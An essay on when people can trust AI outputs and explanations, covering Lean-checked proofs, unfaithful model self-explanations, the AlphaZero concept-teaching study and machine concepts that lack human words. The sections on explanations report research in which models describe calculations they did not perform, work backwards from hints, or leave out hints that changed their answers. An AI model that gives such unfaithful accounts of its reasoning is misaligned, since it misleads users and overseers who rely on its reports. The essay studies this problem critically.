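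In most cases, a user depends on a chatbot more as he would on an instrument than on a person. Ernest Sosa thinks the difference is small. In his view, people learn from both testimony and instruments because both reliably indicate the truth. Freiman and Miller object that people often say false things, and that instruments are reliable only because someone keeps checking them. Early water and mercury thermometers matched at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath, so scientists had to adjust them against each other.

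A chatbot is harder to test than a thermometer. A thermometer that is accurate at 20 and 22 degrees will almost certainly be accurate at 21, but a chatbot that answers two questions correctly may fail on a third that seems to lie between them. If it has answered questions about flu correctly, a user has some reason to trust its next answer about flu, but much less reason to trust its answer about his mother's ward. He may also misunderstand a correct answer, because it is in ordinary language. A thermometer's user can make a similar mistake by reading Fahrenheit as Celsius, but most thermometers have the unit marked on the scale.

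### Checking instead of trusting

Sometimes a reader doesn't have to trust the system. In October 2026, OpenAI released, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 722 mathematical manuscripts that one of its models had written. Many came with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

Without such a check, accepting a long proof requires a lot of trust. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues recommend formal proofs to deal with the unreliability of language models.

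OpenAI had released solutions to ten long-standing problems in August. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no uses of "sorry", the word that marks a step as unproved. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said that a model had generated the arguments and that the company had helped formalise them and took responsibility for their correctness. This is much closer to ordinary testimony than the reply on the man's screen, because the company has vouched for particular results and can answer a challenge by producing the checked proofs. A mathematician who runs the checker herself doesn't need to rely on the word of either the company or the model.

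But the checker establishes only the formal statement, and the reader still has to understand what that says. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so that 3 − 5 = 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof of this statement:

*There are natural numbers a and b such that a < b and a − b = 0.*

Someone who reads the minus sign in the usual way will believe something false, even though every step of the proof is correct. Few mathematicians would miss this in such a short statement. But a statement in research mathematics may depend on dozens of definitions, and a small departure from normal usage in any of them could make a hard problem easy.

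Checking removes nearly all the risk that the formal statement is false, so the remaining risk is mostly that the reader has misunderstood it.

OpenAI says some of the August results resolve two problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The checker can't confirm this, because it doesn't compare the formal statements with what Erdős asked. Someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics has to make that comparison. A reader who knows neither must take an expert's word that the statements match Erdős's problems, and she may understand the expert only approximately. She needs even more help with manuscripts that lack formal proofs, since OpenAI warned, according to The Next Web, that those results could contain errors.

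## AI explanations and internal concepts that differ from ours

A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true, but it gives no information about how a model arrived at the proof. Users often want that information too, especially where nothing like a proof checker exists. Suppose a hospital has an AI system that flags patients who may soon need intensive care. It flags the mother of the man on the telephone, and when her doctor types "Why?", it outputs "She is frail." This explanation could mislead the doctor in three ways:

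1. Its words may not mean what she takes them to mean. She may think of frailty as a matter of age, whereas in medicine a frail patient is one who recovers badly even from minor illnesses.
2. Its words may not describe what happened inside the system. Perhaps the mother's frailty made no difference, and the system flagged her because someone had ordered a blood test at three in the morning.
3. The system may have used an internal concept that matches no human one. Perhaps it grouped her with other patients by a pattern in forty measurements, and "frail" was only the nearest word.

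An internal concept is a distinction that an AI system represents and uses in its computation, whether or not a human word fits it.

If the doctor misreads "frail", she is in the same position as the man who misread the nurse, at least if the system's words have their ordinary public meaning. But if the sentence misdescribes the process, she can believe exactly what it means, and so satisfy the same-content condition, and still be wrong. The problem is then the source, as it was with the speaker who couldn't tell elms from beeches. When the system uses a concept that people lack, the doctor is a little like a novice listening to an expert, except that a novice can borrow the expert's word until she understands it, and there may be no word for the system's concept.

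### Explanations that misdescribe the process

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example. Researchers traced part of the computation inside one of the company's Claude models as it added 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimates roughly how large the sum is, and the other works out its last digit exactly. Suppose the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97. The second path gets a last digit of 5 from the 6 and the 9. Only one number in that range ends in 5, so the answer is 95.

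However, if a user asks the model how it got this answer, it outputs the method children learn at school: 6 and 9 make 15, so write down 5 and carry the 1, then 3, 5 and 1 make 9. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums.

The user can be warranted in believing the answer even though the model's account of how it got there is false. Carrying the 1 is a correct way to add, and she can follow the steps herself, so the explanation gives her a good reason to believe that 36 + 59 = 95. It misleads her only if she concludes that the model carried a 1. Mathematicians also publish proofs that don't retrace how they found their results, and readers don't expect them to. But the user asked how the model got the answer, so she will naturally read the reply as a description of what it did.

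Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it leads to the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match what happens at each layer. The schoolbook explanation of addition is behaviourally faithful whenever the model adds correctly, but it is not explanatorily faithful.

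The difference matters when someone uses an explanation to predict mistakes. A user who believes that the model carries digits would expect mistakes mainly in sums that need a carry. But if the model combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, a bad estimate could also lead to a wrong answer for 41 + 52, which needs no carry.

The evidence for the two paths is limited because, according to Anthropic, the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short questions, and some of what it reveals may come from the tools rather than the model. The researchers also found cases in which a model's explanation matched its computation. For the square root of 0.64, its written steps included the square root of 64, and so did the computation they traced. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation they found no trace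 of. When the question included a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to steps that would lead there. A reader could not have told these cases apart by the wording of the explanations.

Chen, Benton and colleagues measured how often written reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may differ. Leaving out a hint is also less serious than inventing a calculation. But if the hint was wrong, a reader who doesn't know about it has lost her best chance of noticing that the answer is wrong too.

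Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that a complete account of a model and its training data would be incomprehensible, so any explanation people can understand is only approximately correct. How close it has to be depends on what it is for. The doctor doesn't need to know every number in the system's computation, but if the time of the blood test determined the system's output, she needs to know that before she moves the patient to intensive care. Engineers who want a guarantee about the system's behaviour would need far more detail. Explanations, like contents, are similar in particular respects, and the user's purpose helps determine which respects matter.

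### Teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the program for chess concepts that people lack and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

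They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task, and assumed that AlphaZero stores each one as a vector of weights on the activity in one layer of its network. Before it moves, AlphaZero looks ahead along many possible lines of play. The researchers compared the line it preferred with a worse one. Let z⁺ₜ be the activity in the layer after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activity after t moves of the worse line. They looked for a vector v, with most of its weights at zero, that meets this condition:

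v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

Such a vector measures something, such as the activity of White's pieces, that is at least as high in the preferred line as in the alternative at every step. Reversing the condition gives a vector that measures something the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece. Positions that meet the condition serve as examples of the concept.

This method yields many vectors, and most of them are of no use for teaching. The researchers therefore filtered them in two stages:

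- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They checked whether they could reconstruct the vector more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

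About 17 out of every 1,000 candidates would pass both stages. But the novelty test compares games rather than what players know, so it could count an idea as new even if grandmasters understand it but rarely get the chance to use it.

Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They first tried to solve the puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

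| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In a puzzle for one of the concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a black pawn could drive it away, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour drew the pawn forward and weakened Black's king. White could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would have lost without the pawn's advance. In another puzzle for this concept, a quiet queen move prepared White to advance a pawn that was sheltering its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards. Schut and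 colleagues suggest that the concept involves exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position, but admit it isn't obvious exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

The results are encouraging but come from only four people, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises, two falls and a net gain of 11 puzzles imply at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The improvement may well be real, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

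The lack of a reported control group is a more serious problem. After seeing several of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might simply start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but answer that players at this level look for unobvious ideas anyway. Showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions could test this. The researchers made a similar comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from a concept's examples than from random positions. But the concept's examples also improved its play in random positions more than training on random positions did, so even the program seems to have learned something more general than the concept.

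### Concepts that have no human word

The grandmasters didn't need words because they are very good at learning from positions. Doctors and engineers will usually want a name for a new concept, and describing it in existing words is likely to make it sound like something they already know. In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim therefore propose inventing new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and human concepts that people want to teach machines. They think a new word should be general enough to reuse in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise.

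Researchers have added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the model's representation of each word. One word let users control the length of the model's responses, and another made the responses more varied. The experiments show that a model can acquire a stable use for a new word. But people already understand length and variety, so the experiments don't show that a new word can teach a person a concept she lacked.

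There may also be concepts that no word could help people understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide a machine's concepts into those people understand and those people don't. With effort and a good explanation, people may come to understand some of the second group. The rest, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, play a part in the machine's computation but are "effectively untranslatable" into human terms and fundamentally incomprehensible to people.

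People can still learn a concept that can't be translated into their language. The grandmasters learned something of AlphaZero's concepts from examples, without a translation. Children learn many of their first concepts in a similar way, before they have any words to translate them into. A concept is alien in the more worrying sense only if people could not learn it in any way. The chess study can't show whether AlphaZero has such concepts, because the researchers selected concepts that another program could learn from examples and then taught them to people in the same way.

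The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is Ayonrinde and Jaburi's name for the hope that few alien concepts matter. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, given enough time and good tools; in its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either version and invite others to prove or refute them. They think interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside models, depends on at least the weak version.

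#### Representations without an interpretation

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, a paper released in September, propose a way to look for such concepts. A xeno-representation, in their terms, is a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which no adequate human concept is available. They give a hypothetical example of a feature that becomes active in response to all of the following:

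- a deceptive promise in a conversation;
- a deceptive cadence in music, where the harmony avoids the expected ending;
- an exception that changes how a legal rule applies;
- a late step that changes the result of a computer program;
- a picture in which an object that first stood out turns out to be part of the background.

A person might label this feature "violated expectation", but the model may be tracking something more specific. If so, the label is only approximately right, and a researcher who accepts it is in much the same position as a hearer whose belief is close to, but not the same as, the one the speaker expressed.

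Pierucci and colleagues distinguish designating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers can designate a representation by specifying where it occurs in the model, when it is active and what happens when they strengthen or suppress it. To interpret it, they must also say what it represents in terms that people understand. A representation would be a good candidate for a xeno-representation if researchers could locate it repeatedly and it reliably affected the model's behavior, but every label proposed for it turned out to be poor or unstable.

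They leave open whether any trained model contains such a representation, but they give a mathematical reason to think one could exist. There are only countably many finite descriptions, while an infinite set of internal states has uncountably many subsets, so most possible distinctions between states have no description. A real network has finitely many states, but there are still 2^N ways to divide N states in two. With only 300 states, there are more ways to divide them than there are atoms in the observable universe.

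This reasoning shows very little about models in particular, because it applies equally to the states of a human brain. Almost all of these divisions are arbitrary and serve no purpose in a brain or a model. Pierucci and colleagues accept that the argument does not show which distinctions a trained model uses. They also leave it unclear whether "no adequate human concept" means that people don't yet have one or couldn't have one. The lack of a word doesn't prove either. English lacks the separate basic words that Russian has for light and dark blue, but English speakers can still tell the two apart.

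#### What a model can put into words

Even if a model uses only concepts that people understand, its explanations may leave many of them out. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed a method that identifies internal activity that makes particular words more likely later in the model's output. They call the set of representations it finds J-space. J-space covers only part of the model's internal activity, so some representations that affect an answer may not directly influence the explanation.

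A representation outside J-space could still be an ordinary one, like the sense of balance that a cyclist uses to steer but couldn't describe. And a representation inside J-space might make the model more likely to use a word that fits it only roughly, as "frail" might fit the pattern in forty measurements. J-space therefore indicates what a model can report, but not which of its concepts people could understand.

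Pierucci and colleagues describe another method, which translates internal activity into ordinary language and then reconstructs the activity from the translation. The better the reconstruction, the more information the translation preserved. This would be a good check on a label such as "violated expectation", although a program that reconstructs activity from words might use cues that a human reader would miss.

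### What replaces a shared upbringing

People who speak to each other have usually grown up with similar bodies in a similar world, and have spent years correcting each other's words. A language model lacks most of this, but Pierucci and colleagues expect many of its distinctions to match human ones because it learns from human writing and feedback.

AlphaZero had even less contact with people, since it had never seen a human game. Yet McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity in its network. The most natural explanation is that some distinctions help any player win at chess. Both people and programs have to keep track of threats to the king, for example.

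Researchers disagree about how far this goes outside chess. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable models tend towards the same representation of reality even when they learn from different kinds of data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found much weaker evidence for this after adjusting for model size, though the models still matched in which items they placed close together. Two models might both place cats near leopards, for example, but differ in how far they place either from furniture. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same internal features for smallness and opposites in English, French and Chinese, and that the proportion of its features shared between languages is more than twice that of a smaller model.

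This is evidence that models converge with one another, or across languages, but not that they converge with people. Several models could share a distinction that no human has. The chess evidence is more direct, but researchers found many of those concepts by looking for ones they already had. Pierucci and colleagues argue that interpretability research has this bias in general, because its methods often start from human labels. McGrath and colleagues also used a method that did not start from labels, and it too found factors that people could interpret. But people still had to judge whether they could interpret them, and familiar ideas are easier to recognise than unfamiliar ones.

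Mutual correction is harder to replace. In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) discuss a household robot that puts a birthday cake on the patio. When its owner asks why, it could answer that the cake has to stay cool. That is true but useless, since she already knows it. She expected to find the cake in the fridge, so she needs to hear that it was too big to fit or that it is cold outside. Spillner and colleagues call such differences between user and machine their uncommon ground. The robot can find them most easily by asking what she expected. She might also correct the robot, for instance if she doesn't think a patio is a suitable place for a cake.

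This is much closer to a human conversation than a one-off explanation is. But Spillner and colleagues designed their proposal for robots that store explicit facts and rules, such as "very big items do not fit in the fridge". The robot and its owner share the concepts of a cake and a fridge, and differ only about the facts. A neural network has no such list in which someone could find and change the point of disagreement.

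Correction also went only one way in the chess study, from AlphaZero to the grandmasters, because AlphaZero could not detect what they had misunderstood and choose its next example accordingly. Schut and colleagues suggest letting learners play their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies. Grandmasters could then find out why their ideas fail, even if AlphaZero never adapted its examples to them.

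### Testing whether someone has learned the concept

A grandmaster who solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's moves may have acquired one of its concepts or only something similar.

If his concept has the same reference as AlphaZero's, the two pick out the same positions. His choice of moves can't establish that they do. He might have learned to look for quiet moves that prepare a surprising sacrifice, which could lead him to many of AlphaZero's moves even if AlphaZero uses a different distinction.

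AlphaZero's vector must also represent something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when activity in a network represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property, so that altering it can make the network treat something as having the property when it doesn't. Showing that a vector is usually higher in good lines of play satisfies only the first condition. To test the other two, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether AlphaZero's play changed as they expected.

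The grandmaster could easily refer to the same concept by calling it "C17" and meaning whatever the vector picks out. But he would be like the radio listener who knew almost nothing about neutrinos, and hearing that C17 was present in a position wouldn't help him choose a move.

Peet's account of knowledge suggests a stricter test, because it requires agreement in truth value that could not easily have failed. The grandmasters matched AlphaZero's move in 25% of the puzzles before the teaching and in 47% of the new puzzles afterwards. Most positions allow dozens of moves, so they weren't guessing, but 47% is far from reliable agreement. The figure may underestimate what they learned, since someone can recognise an idea and then miscalculate how to carry it out. It would be better to ask them separately whether the concept applies to a position and what they would play.

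A learner also needs to notice when something counts against what he has learned. A grandmaster can do this by playing through a recommended line and looking for a better defence. Researchers could test this directly by mixing a few bad lines in with AlphaZero's good ones. A learner who accepted them all would have been copying the machine, even if he went on to solve many puzzles.

Three kinds of test would together give good evidence that someone has learned a machine's concept:

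- **Prediction.** The learner judges new cases before seeing the system's result. The cases should include some where the nearest human concept would give a different answer. If the label "violated expectation" fits a feature in 95 out of 100 ordinary texts, another 100 ordinary texts will reveal little, but a dozen surprising stories that leave the feature inactive would show what the label gets wrong.
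- **Transfer.** The learner uses the concept for something he wasn't taught to do, such as composing a new chess position that illustrates it or teaching it to another player. If several players pass it on in turn, researchers can check for drift by comparing the last player's judgements with the original vector.
- **Asking back.** The learner says what he thinks the concept is, or what he thinks made the difference, and checks this against the system.

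The last test needs care with language models, because if the doctor asks the hospital's system whether it flagged the patient because of the blood test, its answer may be no more faithful than its first explanation. She would do better to have someone run the system again on the same record, with the time of the blood test changed to noon. If the flag disappears, the time of the test mattered. If the flag stays when the entries recording the patient's frailty are changed instead, she has good reason to reject the explanation, even if she never finds out what concept the system was using.
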